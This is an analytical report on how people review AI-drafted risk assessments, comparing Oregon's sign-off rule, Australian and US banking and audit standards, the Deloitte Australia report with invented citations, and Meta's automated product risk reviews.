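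ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, how to allocate responsibility, what to record, and how to approve and revisit the result. It contains no requirements, so nobody can certify compliance with it. It deals with the AI system being assessed, and its approval process is the same whether a person or an AI system drafted the assessment.

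### Effective challenge

American bank supervisors have long expected a more demanding kind of review. Banks use mathematical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and a wrong or misused model can cost them a lot of money. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this "model risk", known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7.

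Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers and when pay and company culture support criticism. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching a credit model on time has a reason to overlook its flaws. Competence means enough technical knowledge to analyse and criticise the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management. Without influence, a reviewer can report a serious flaw and the bank may still use the model.

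Supervisors wrote these conditions for the review of models. They would also suit the review of a single risk assessment, but the two kinds of review can reveal different errors. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, and 310 default instead of the expected 200 or so. A specialist who compares predictions with outcomes will see that the model is too optimistic. A clerk who reviews the files one at a time probably won't, because a borrower with a correct 2% score can also default. But the clerk may notice an extra zero in one borrower's income, which the specialist's totals would hide.

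### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but now defines it as challenge by "objective experts" with appropriate expertise, enough independence to remain objective, and the standing and influence to effect change.

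The definition no longer includes incentives. The agencies mention them later, listing misaligned incentives between a model's developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest. They also say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its risk department. A bank can therefore argue that its reviewers are independent enough without putting them in a separate unit. This may spare small teams some bureaucracy, but it makes independence harder for an outsider to check, because an organisation chart is much easier to inspect than a reviewer's objectivity.

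The new guidance also has less force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it violates the law or engages in unsafe or unsound practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the OCC also withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

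The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which takes actions as well as producing output, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers conventional statistical models and other AI models. Suppose a bank has a conventional model that estimates a company's chance of default, and a chatbot that writes a memo on the same company. Effective challenge applies to the conventional model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the bank's general risk management to determine the controls for the chatbot. Yet the memo may be harder to review than the model's estimate, because it gives no single number to compare with what later happens.

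The agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about generative and agentic AI. Meanwhile, Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations, mainly to gather facts and without mandating particular practices. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that examiners may use.

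The OCC then partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that introduced a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. The title follows a recent executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more powerful systems.

The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means approval before use, the term's strict sense. "Human-on-the-loop" means a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank might use the first for a memo on a large loan and the second for software that blocks suspicious card payments,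 because approving each block would take too long. The choice can depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can reverse a mistake.

The framework creates no new expectations for banks. Its general principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. But an internal draft can also have serious consequences if it is a risk assessment that a lending committee relies on.

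Under the framework, a bank may also consider the degree of human oversight when it classifies a system's risk. The European Commission's draft guidance, by contrast, does not let a provider lower a system's classification simply by adding human involvement. The American approach makes some sense because good review reduces risk, but a bank that assumes its review is good could put a system in a lower tier, apply weaker controls and never find out that its reviewers approve everything.

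The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. A footnote records that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, but does not identify the person or describe the checks. Many organisations could produce a similar statement about an AI-written risk assessment. It would show that someone accepted responsibility for the text, but not how much of it that person checked.

### Oregon's sign-off rule

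Oregon's state government requires a responsible person to confirm that an AI output is factually correct and suitable to use, and that they would vouch for it. The rule is in the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a two-page part of the state's policy on responsible AI use dated 16 June. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly and comfortably, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me."

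For each use of AI, the documentation must specify what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. A log of reviewers and what they reviewed, and a process for auditing that log, are necessary only "if deemed appropriate". Often an existing step is enough, such as signing a document, sending it or closing a ticket.

Under Oregon's rule, a reviewer of low-risk work, meaning internal work that does not affect anyone's rights, should scan the draft and verify the critical facts that would cause harm if wrong. Oregon lists these as names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and conclusions. Suppose an agency asks an AI system to assess the flood risk to a warehouse of spare office furniture. The draft gives the date of the last drainage inspection and the building's height above the river, cites the agency's storage policy, and concludes that the risk is low. The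 reviewer would look up the inspection, the height and the policy, consider whether "low" follows from them, and send the report. Sending it can serve as the record of the review.

This is more practical than anything in the NIST framework or the ISO standards because it directs the reviewer to particular items on the page, but it can miss omissions. If the drains failed the inspection and the draft mentions only the inspection date, every item on the list is correct except the conclusion. A reviewer who opens the inspection report will probably see the problem, but one who confirms the date in a calendar may not.

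The instructions also fall short of the rule's own definition of review, because scanning a report and verifying its critical facts does not confirm that the whole output is factually correct. This hardly matters for a report on a furniture warehouse, where a full check might take longer than writing the report by hand. But in a longer assessment of something more important, many details that look minor could together support the wrong conclusion.

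The European Data Protection Supervisor describes how some operators hesitate to override a machine for fear that it was right. The declaration may help to counter this fear because, in Oregon, reviewers are responsible for any wrong output they release. But the declaration tests reviewers' willingness to accept responsibility, which depends partly on how much they trust the system. Someone who believes the AI is almost never wrong can honestly make the declaration after a quick glance.

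The usual records would also reveal little. If a reviewer corrects the height of the warehouse and sends the report, the sent document does not by itself show that the AI made an error. An agency that relies on such approvals could not even calculate how often its reviewers override the AI. The British data protection regulator, by contrast, expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it.

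#### When a sample is enough

Oregon accepts that checking a sample may be enough for repetitive processes. Its example is optical character recognition, in which software converts scanned pages into text. The rule does not specify a sample size.

Suppose an agency scans 10,000 forms, checks 200 at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the forms were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 13% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times). The agency can be fairly confident that less than about 1.5% of the forms are wrong, but that could still be almost 150 forms. Even a perfect check of 200 forms catches, on average, only 2% of the errors in the batch.

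Checking a sample is therefore a good way to estimate a system's reliability, but it corrects few of the individual mistakes. That is acceptable if the typical mistake is a misread postcode. A hundred unexamined errors would be harder to accept if the 10,000 outputs were assessments of which children might be at risk of abuse. The rule's wording would not clearly prevent the agency from calling that work repetitive, although it should fall under the stricter provision for higher-risk cases.

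#### What higher-risk uses add

That provision is one sentence long. For a use the state has flagged as higher-risk, staff must identify the risks and the review requirements in more detail, including concrete mitigations and safeguards. The rule does not require a second reviewer, a specialist, a fixed log or a check of every source. Each agency must work out its own method, so the rule gives its most precise instructions for the lowest-risk uses.

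The rule ends by linking its contents to the NIST framework. It cites NIST provisions on responsibilities, leadership, human-AI oversight, periodic review, deactivating systems, and appeals and overrides. But the two-page rule contains no procedure for deactivation or appeals. It also cites nothing from NIST's "measure" function, and none of its requirements would measure how well reviewers perform.

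### Australia's internal and external review

The Australian government's pilot framework for AI assurance guides agencies through a written assessment before they go ahead with an AI "use case", such as a tool for sorting benefit claims. The framework's final part, *Internal review and next steps*, divides the review among several people.

A qualified legal adviser first records whether they are satisfied that the use case and its use of data meet legal requirements, with their name, position and the date. The adviser can choose "am" or "am not", so the form can be used to record an objection. Oregon's declaration has only a positive version, and a reviewer who cannot make it doesn't release the output. If the use case changes significantly, the agency must repeat the legal review.

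The agency then lists every risk it has rated medium or high and every "no" answer in certain sections of the assessment. An internal governance body must review both the list and the assessment. The body can accept medium risks, recommend ways to reduce them, or refuse to accept a risk and recommend that the agency drop the project.

If a high risk remains, the agency must consider whether an external review would help, but it does not have to commission one. If it commissions a review, it must consider the recommendations, though it decides which to adopt and whether to proceed. It records who carried out the review, when, what they recommended and how the agency responded to each point. An outsider could later see from this record which advice the agency rejected, which Oregon's sign-off would usually not show.

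Reviewers in Australia examine an agency's plan to use a tool, while reviewers in Oregon examine the tool's outputs. An agency could complete every step of the Australian process and still let staff approve outputs unread, unless its assessment had dealt with that risk. Oregon's reviewers could check every output carefully but never ask whether the agency should be using the tool.

The Australian steps could also apply to an AI-generated assessment. If an official had a chatbot fill in the form, the governance body would be reviewing the chatbot's work. If the chatbot rated a serious risk "low", the summary's list of medium and high risks would omit it, and the body could find it only by reading the full assessment critically. Without a high rating, nothing would prompt the agency to consider outside reviewers.

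### Six requirements compared

The table compares these documents on six things that a reviewer needs. None of them sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. The OCC's framework for examiners comes closest, since a bank may consider the volume of work when deciding how closely people should be involved.

| Document and what people review | Competence | Authority | Access to evidence | Time | Independence | Record |
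|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile: mainly systems | Operators' skills | Override and shutdown | Source checks suggested | Not set | Assessors from outside the front-line development team | Oversight procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42001: mainly systems | Required | Power to override suggested | Left to the organisation | Not set | Impartial internal auditors | Risk and impact assessments |
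| ISO/IEC 42005: systems | Left to the organisation | Approval process | Impact assessment | Not set | Left to the organisation | Assessment and results |
| Federal Reserve, 2011: models | Technical knowledge | Influence | Model documentation and tests | Not set | Stronger with separation from developers | Model and validation documents |
| Federal Reserve, 2026: models, except generative and agentic AI | Expertise | Standing and influence | Test results and real outcomes | Not set | Enough to remain objective | "Adequate documentation" |
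| State of Oregon: outputs | Approved reviewers, no set qualification | Named final approver | Citations and sources recommended | Not set | Not required | Sign-off, with an optional log |
| *Internal review and next steps*: planned uses | Qualified legal adviser | Can recommend against proceeding | Full assessment and risk table | Not set | Internal body, with optional external review | Legal statement, recommendations and any response to external review |

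## Audit and assurance: supervision standards, auditors' behaviour and the Deloitte Australia report

In a financial audit, an independent firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors can't check every transaction, so they first assess where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and concentrate their tests there. Generative AI can now draft this risk assessment.

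Audit firms already have detailed rules for reviewing drafts, because junior staff do much of the work and a partner signs the opinion. These rules are binding, unlike the NIST framework, and require a record of who reviewed the work.

### What a wrong risk rating does to an audit

Auditing standards treat the chance of approving materially wrong accounts as a combination of two other risks, which textbooks usually write as a product:

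audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong before the auditors test anything. Detection risk is the chance that their tests miss the error. Auditors rarely put exact figures on either, but the formula that combines them shows how a mistake in assessing the first risk affects the testing that follows.

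Suppose a firm will accept a 5% audit risk, meaning a 5% chance of missing a material error in a manufacturer's reported sales. If it assesses the risk that the sales are wrong at 50%, it needs tests that would miss the error no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose an AI tool drafts the assessment and puts that risk at 20%, and the reviewer agrees. Tests that miss the error 25% of the time would then seem sufficient. If the true risk is 50%, the audit risk is 12.5%, although the firm believes it is 5%.

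Omitting a risk can do more damage. If the draft doesn't mention sales, the team may design no tests for them, and the audit risk approaches the full 50%. A reviewer can question a rating in the draft but has to think of a missing risk unaided. Auditors must revise their assessment if later evidence contradicts it, but testing an area lightly produces little evidence.

### The duties of the partner who signs

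The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1201* makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for the whole engagement and for properly supervising the team. The partner, or a manager who assists, must review the team's work to judge whether it achieved its purpose and whether the results support the conclusions. How closely they supervise depends partly on the risk involved and on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

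AS 1201 was written with people in mind and refers to the work of "engagement team members", a term that does not cover software. The standard still binds the partner when an AI tool drafts the list of risks. If a junior auditor has the tool draft the list and puts it in the audit file, the list is the junior's work, and the duty to review it applies as usual. If the partner prompts the tool personally, there is no junior to supervise, but the partner is still responsible for the engagement.

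Matching supervision to ability is harder with an AI tool. A partner who knows that a junior is careful with figures but weak on leases can look harder at the leases. A language model may write just as fluently about the subjects it gets wrong as about those it gets right. The partner can also ask the junior where a claim came from, whereas a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

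The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many other countries use, impose similar duties.

| Duty | US standard | International standard | Applied to an AI-drafted list of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise and review | AS 1201 | ISA 220 | Someone senior must judge whether the work behind the list supports it |
| Assess risks | AS 2110 | ISA 315 | The list needs a reasonable basis in knowledge of the company |
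| Judge evidence | AS 1105 | ISA 500 | Auditors must consider whether the information behind the list is relevant and reliable |
| Keep records | AS 1215 | ISA 230 | The file must identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when |

The explanatory material in the current ISA 220 (Revised) lists automation bias and anchoring among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgement.

ISA 315, revised in 2019, has a more practical safeguard against omissions. After identifying the risks, auditors must reconsider whether they were right to find none in the remaining material balances and types of transaction. If an AI draft omits a manufacturer's material provision for warranty claims, auditors should catch the omission at this step.

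AS 2110 requires the key members of the audit team to discuss where the accounts could be wrong, including through fraud. The standard doesn't cover AI drafts of the risk assessment, so it doesn't specify whether the team should hold this discussion before reading one. A team that holds the discussion first has its own list of risks to compare with the tool's.

The PCAOB's 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis cover software that examines large amounts of electronic data, for example by matching every invoice to a delivery and a payment. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors may use one analysis both to find risks and as evidence that the sales are real, but it must achieve the objectives of both procedures. A tool that only picks out odd-looking invoices may be good enough for finding risks but not as evidence. Auditors must also evaluate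 the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outsiders and passed on to them. The body that issues the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) proposed a revised ISA 500 in 2022, then merged the work into a wider project on audit evidence and responses to risk.

Under AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement must be able to understand from the file what the team did and concluded. The file must also record who reviewed the work and when, which is more than Oregon's usual sign-off provides. The standard predates generative AI and does not expressly require the file to mark which passages an AI tool wrote.

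The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024) tightened some of these rules and also revised AS 1201. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the changes clarify that partners must exercise due professional care in supervision and review. They also cut the time for assembling the final audit file from 45 days to 14, which leaves auditors less time to reconstruct a review afterwards.

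### What regulators have found and advised since 2024

In July 2024, PCAOB staff published *Staff Update on Outreach Activities*, based on conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Auditors Are Currently Using Generative AI* (2024) reported that some firms had not changed their policies on supervision and review. Staff who used an AI tool remained responsible for the results, and these firms expected supervisors to apply "the same level of diligence" as to any other work.

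That principle settles who is responsible, but reviewers who check an AI draft as they would a junior's memo may look for the wrong errors. They can usually assume that a contract cited by a junior exists, and concentrate on whether the junior understood it. With an AI draft, they need to check both that the contract exists and that the draft interprets it correctly.

Later remarks from the PCAOB show more concern about the reviewer's state of mind. The law firm King & Spalding reports that George Botic, then acting chair, warned that AI may erode professional skepticism, the questioning attitude that standards require of auditors. The PCAOB speech *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* suggested that "human-in-the-lead" might be a better aim than a human in the loop.

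In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published its first guidance on AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The FRC found that none of the firms formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality, though they could count how often staff used them.

A second set of guidance, covering both generative and agentic tools, followed on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator.

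The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes bad output from good output that people misuse. In one example, a tool correctly finds and summarises the leases in a set of contracts. An auditor mistakes this for a full summary of the contracts, does no further work on them, and so may miss other obligations that belong in the accounts. Checking the tool's statements about leases would not reveal the mistake, because those statements are true. The FRC also warns that an auditor may treat the output of an AI risk assessment tool as a conclusion when the firm intended it only to inform the auditor's judgement.

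The FRC suggests that auditors reviewing an AI-generated list of risks also identify potential risks themselves and compare the two lists. This is one of the few pieces of official advice on finding risks that the tool missed. It is optional, and the FRC does not say that auditors should make their own list before reading the tool's. Auditors who read the tool's list first may find it hard to think of other risks.

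The FRC lets firms review less if a tool has performed well in testing. The error formula from the first section supports this up to a point. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, 4% of its outputs are still wrong after review. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time leaves fewer errors even with no review. But the 2% has to come from tests that resemble the audit in question, and the FRC notes that firms usually can't examine a model's training data.

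The guidance also accepts that a less reliable procedure can be the better choice. Suppose a company has 5,000 contracts, 40 of which contain an unusual clause. A tool that reads them all and misses 5% of the clauses finds 38. An auditor who reads a random sample of 100 contracts without error finds, on average, fewer than one. Although the tool is less accurate, it gives the audit team far more information about where the risks are.

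One of the FRC's worked examples follows a tool that summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors spot risks:

1. The tool divides the minutes into labelled passages, so that it can cite them.
2. It summarises each meeting separately.
3. It reads all the minutes together for themes that no single meeting would reveal.
4. It combines the results, with a citation for each part, and includes matters whose relevance is doubtful.
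5. An auditor who understands the company reads the minutes and checks the summary against them.

The last step uses up much of the time that a summary normally saves. The auditor can still use the summary to find passages that deserve a second reading, and might notice something they would otherwise have missed. The hypothetical firm requires closer review where the summary conflicts with what the auditor already believed about the company, or affects the risk assessment. The first condition could let through an error that agrees with the auditor's expectations.

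The FRC applies a looser standard to the web version of its guidance. According to a notice on the page, an AI tool converted the text from a PDF and no human verified the result. An error there would probably do little harm because the official PDF is available, and readers are told that the conversion is unchecked.

Smaller firms may find this harder. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, told CFO Brew that it is "almost impossible" for them to develop some AI tools because they lack the money. A firm that buys its tools depends more on what the vendor discloses and has fewer specialists to test them.

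### Auditors' behaviour in experiments

The best-known experiment on auditors and AI, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla, 2022), found that auditors relied too little on AI. The researchers asked auditors to evaluate a client's complex estimate and gave them evidence that contradicted it. They told some auditors that the evidence came from a human specialist and others that it came from their firm's AI system.

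Auditors proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from a specialist. The gap was wider when the client had used relatively objective inputs for its estimate. In an invented example, a bank expects loan losses of $10 million, but the evidence points to $14 million. An auditor might ask the bank to add $3 million if that evidence came from a specialist, but only $2 million if it came from the AI.

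The evidence was the same except for its source, so the source explains the difference. This effect, called algorithm aversion, favours the client because its figure is corrected less. The experiment does not show how large the adjustment should have been.

The experiment is also a poor guide to how auditors treat AI drafts. Its participants started from the client's estimate, which the AI contradicted. When a tool writes the first draft of a risk assessment, the reviewer starts from the AI's rating, and anchoring would pull them towards it. The experiment also predates the spread of generative AI, so its participants had much less experience of such systems than auditors have now.

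In a 1994 experiment, Robert Ramsay compared how well audit managers and less senior auditors found errors in colleagues' working papers. Managers were better at finding conceptual errors, such as a conclusion that didn't follow, while the less senior auditors were better at finding mechanical ones, such as a figure that didn't match its source. Invented references are closer to mechanical errors, so a firm that uses AI to replace junior work and sends the draft straight to a partner may lose the people best placed to notice them.

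### The Deloitte report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this framework, an IT system helps decide when jobseekers lose benefits for failing to meet their obligations. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the law and official policy, then deliver a statement of assurance and a final report.

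The standards described above did not apply to the Deloitte report because it was not an audit of accounts. But the department was buying something similar, an independent expert judgement on whether the system was working as intended.

Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the code, but just before delivering the work the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". The tools shortened a summary of a court case and completed and formatted the citations, but by Deloitte's account people made the assessment itself.

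#### The invented sources

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the department published the report in August (Fortune, 2025). The *Australian Financial Review* was the first to report his discovery.

Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) contain the newspaper's questions. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, with page numbers, and Crawford confirmed that neither existed. An article it attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. The report also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the newspaper's enquiry, Deloitte had used that article, which was about conditions on welfare, to support a point about software design.

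A few days later the newspaper asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case on the unlawful automated recovery of welfare debts. The report attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's orders, but the orders contained neither the sentences nor paragraphs with those numbers. The report also misspelled the judge's name, and in three places its citation for the case led to an unrelated migration dispute.

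Rudge considered the quotation the more serious error because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report. Rudge also described the academic references as "tokens of legitimacy" that Deloitte had cited without reading, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*.

#### The checks that missed them

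Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance said the whole team had been trained in generative AI, including on the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials. The firm said staff had reviewed the MyAssist output and corrected some errors but not all. But six weeks later, in an apology to the department from Deloitte (2025), its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

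Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different remedies. The process was too weak if staff followed it and still missed the errors, but if they skipped steps, it might have worked had they followed it. Neither letter identifies who checked the citations or what they compared them with.

The client also had a chance to catch the errors. According to a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a department employee emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" in the draft three days before delivery. Nine entries were about broken links in footnotes, and three were about page numbers.

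Somebody had therefore clicked through the links in the footnotes. A broken link can mean a typing error, a page that has moved or a source that never existed, but the email's sender treated every case as a typing error. The invented books and articles had no links, so this check could not have exposed them, but searching a library catalogue for their titles probably would have.

The department's documents show that a much more thorough check followed the newspaper's enquiries. The checkers marked each reference "Accurate" or "Review required" and found many smaller faults, such as wrong dates, swapped author names and a report attributed to the wrong Senate committee. But three footnotes gave the same wrong number for an Ombudsman's report, and the checkers flagged two of them and marked the third "Accurate". The slip is trivial, but they made it even though they knew the document contained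 errors and were looking only for errors.

Deloitte carried out its own second review under its chief risk officer and delivered corrected versions on 26 September. It did this work without AI, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The online notice for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections on 3 February 2026 but does not list them.

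#### What the client learned, and what it got back

The revised report discloses the use of a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, and Futurism identifies the model as GPT-4o. Deloitte told the department that the new passage recorded the tool agreed for the technical work, though many readers took it as the explanation for the false references. In its letter to the Department of Finance, the firm attributed the citation errors to the tools it had used at the publishing stage. MyAssist also ran on GPT-4o, along with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so knowing the model is not enough to tell which use of it produced the errors.

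Deloitte and the department also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. The firm wrote that it had told the department about the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. Rishniw added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract price.

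Deloitte says the corrections do not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for the analysis of the code, which did not depend on law journals, but less convincing for the legal passages. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more real ones, which suggests that the original claim did not come from any particular source.

The department's checklist supports that suspicion in at least one case. It lists a false article by Adams about what the social security system teaches about regulating behaviour and, as the replacement, a real article by Adams about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. Someone seems to have looked for a genuine work by the same author, when they should have asked what evidence the sentence had rested on.

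The consequences have been mostly commercial. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (December 2025) reported that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada, where a C$1.6 million health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador cited studies that did not exist. According to Canadian Accountant (2026), the province's accounting regulator declined to investigate a complaint because of how Deloitte had structured its companies. Clients may value an accounting firm's name partly because the firm is subject to professional rules, but those rules may not cover its consulting work.

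### A lawyer files the wrong draft

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered a petition full of false citations, including one to a case that did not exist. The lawyer said that AI software normally did the research and wrote the first draft, and that the lawyer then verified every citation and revised the text. The lawyer claimed to have followed this process and removed the false citations, but then to have made the final edits in the wrong file and submitted the AI's original draft.

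If that is true, the reviewer caught every false citation and the errors still reached the court. Karl Hopkins, a British public sector practitioner, uses the case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* to argue that approval should attach to a specific version of a document, so that any later change is visible. AS 1215 sets a similar rule for auditors. Once the deadline for the audit file has passed, they may not delete anything from it, and each addition must show who made it, when and why.

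The judges held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse failing to verify the citations, and they referred the lawyer to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. They did not decide whether to believe the lawyer.

They also read the corrected version and found a different fault. The petition asked the court to review a type of order that it had no power to review at that stage, under Florida case law dating back to at least 1979. The supposedly verified draft mentioned none of that case law. Checking each citation in a draft can remove every false one without revealing that the decisive case is missing. Similarly, an auditor can verify every risk on an AI's list and overlook the one that the tool left out.

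### AI in the certification of medical devices

Certification bodies for medical devices also review risk assessments. Before a company can sell most higher-risk devices in the European Union, an independent organisation called a notified body examines its technical documents, including an analysis of the device's risks. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* reports on a conference panel in Barcelona about the use of AI by notified bodies and manufacturers.

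A manufacturer could therefore use AI to draft a risk analysis, and a notified body could then use AI to examine it. Under EU law, the people responsible for the final review and the certification decision must be the notified body's own employees. If they see only an AI summary of the analysis, a hazard that the manufacturer's tool omitted will be missing from both documents. To find it, they would have to start from the device and how patients will use it.

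## Meta's automated product risk reviews and the British regulator's answer

A technology company that assesses the risks of its own products has more freedom to decide who checks what than an audit firm, where standards make one partner responsible for reviewing the team's work. In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began to automate much of its risk assessment. British campaigners responded by asking their regulator to declare that assessments produced mainly by automation do not normally meet the legal standard.

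### From approval by specialists to an instant decision

For years, before Meta launched a new feature, teams of reviewers considered whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help misleading content to spread. These reviewers were humans in the loop in the strict sense, because Meta could not release an update to its billions of users until they had approved it, as Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

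Part of the process had a legal basis. In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, reached an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over its handling of personal information. Current and former employees told NPR that this agreement required Meta to review the privacy of its products. A 2019 settlement with the FTC, which included a $5 billion penalty, expressly requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch. Both agreements concern privacy, so Meta has more freedom to change how it reviews other risks, such as harm to teenagers or the spread of false claims.

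The internal documents that NPR obtained describe a new process:

1. The team building a product completes a questionnaire about it.
2. In most cases the team then receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
3. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met those requirements.

Specialists still review some projects by hand, for example if a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. They no longer do so by default, and the product team decides whether to involve them.

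Under this process, the team checks the product against the AI's assessment, but nobody has to check the assessment itself. Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests new contacts to teenagers, and the AI system requires it to hide users' locations. If the system overlooked the risk that the feature would suggest adult strangers, the team could truthfully confirm that it had met every requirement and still launch the feature with that risk. The system also relies on the team's answers to the questionnaire, which may leave out dangers the team hasn't noticed.

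According to the documents, Meta would soon automate "up to 90%" of all its risk assessments. In an internal post in March 2025, Michel Protti, then its chief privacy officer for product, had described the plan as automating reviews and giving product teams more say in 90% of cases. The figure is therefore a planned share of cases, not a measure of the system's accuracy or of the share of total risk it handles. If Meta sorts the cases correctly, the other 10% could contain most of the risk.

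### What Meta and its former staff said

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits automated decisions on projects that people do not assess. According to an internal announcement, decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. That may partly protect European users, though staff in Ireland could use similar AI tools.

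But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. This doesn't necessarily contradict its statement, because a sensitive area can contain trivial cases, such as a new font in the settings of teenagers' accounts. So it matters how Meta decides that a case is low-risk. If a company automates 18,000 reviews a year and the system underestimates the risk in 1% of them, 180 misjudged projects could launch without a specialist seeing them.

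Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in a conversation with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would initially cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He said people write down in advance the decisions they would otherwise have to repeat, and the system applies them. People would handle any issues the system flags or does not cover, he said.

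On this account, people exercise their judgement when they write the rules, but someone still has to notice when a rule does not suit a product. For example, a rule requiring Meta to delete photos after 30 days might work well for ordinary messages but would do little to reduce the main danger of a feature that leads people to send photos by mistake.

Sherman's hypothetical example, a set of rules on deleting data, ended with a human review, but NPR's documents show that manual review was no longer the default. Both could be accurate if the final reviewer belongs to the product team.

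Former staff doubted that product teams were suited to this role. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An anonymous former executive expected that launching products faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks. American bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on effective challenge reflected a similar concern about incentives.

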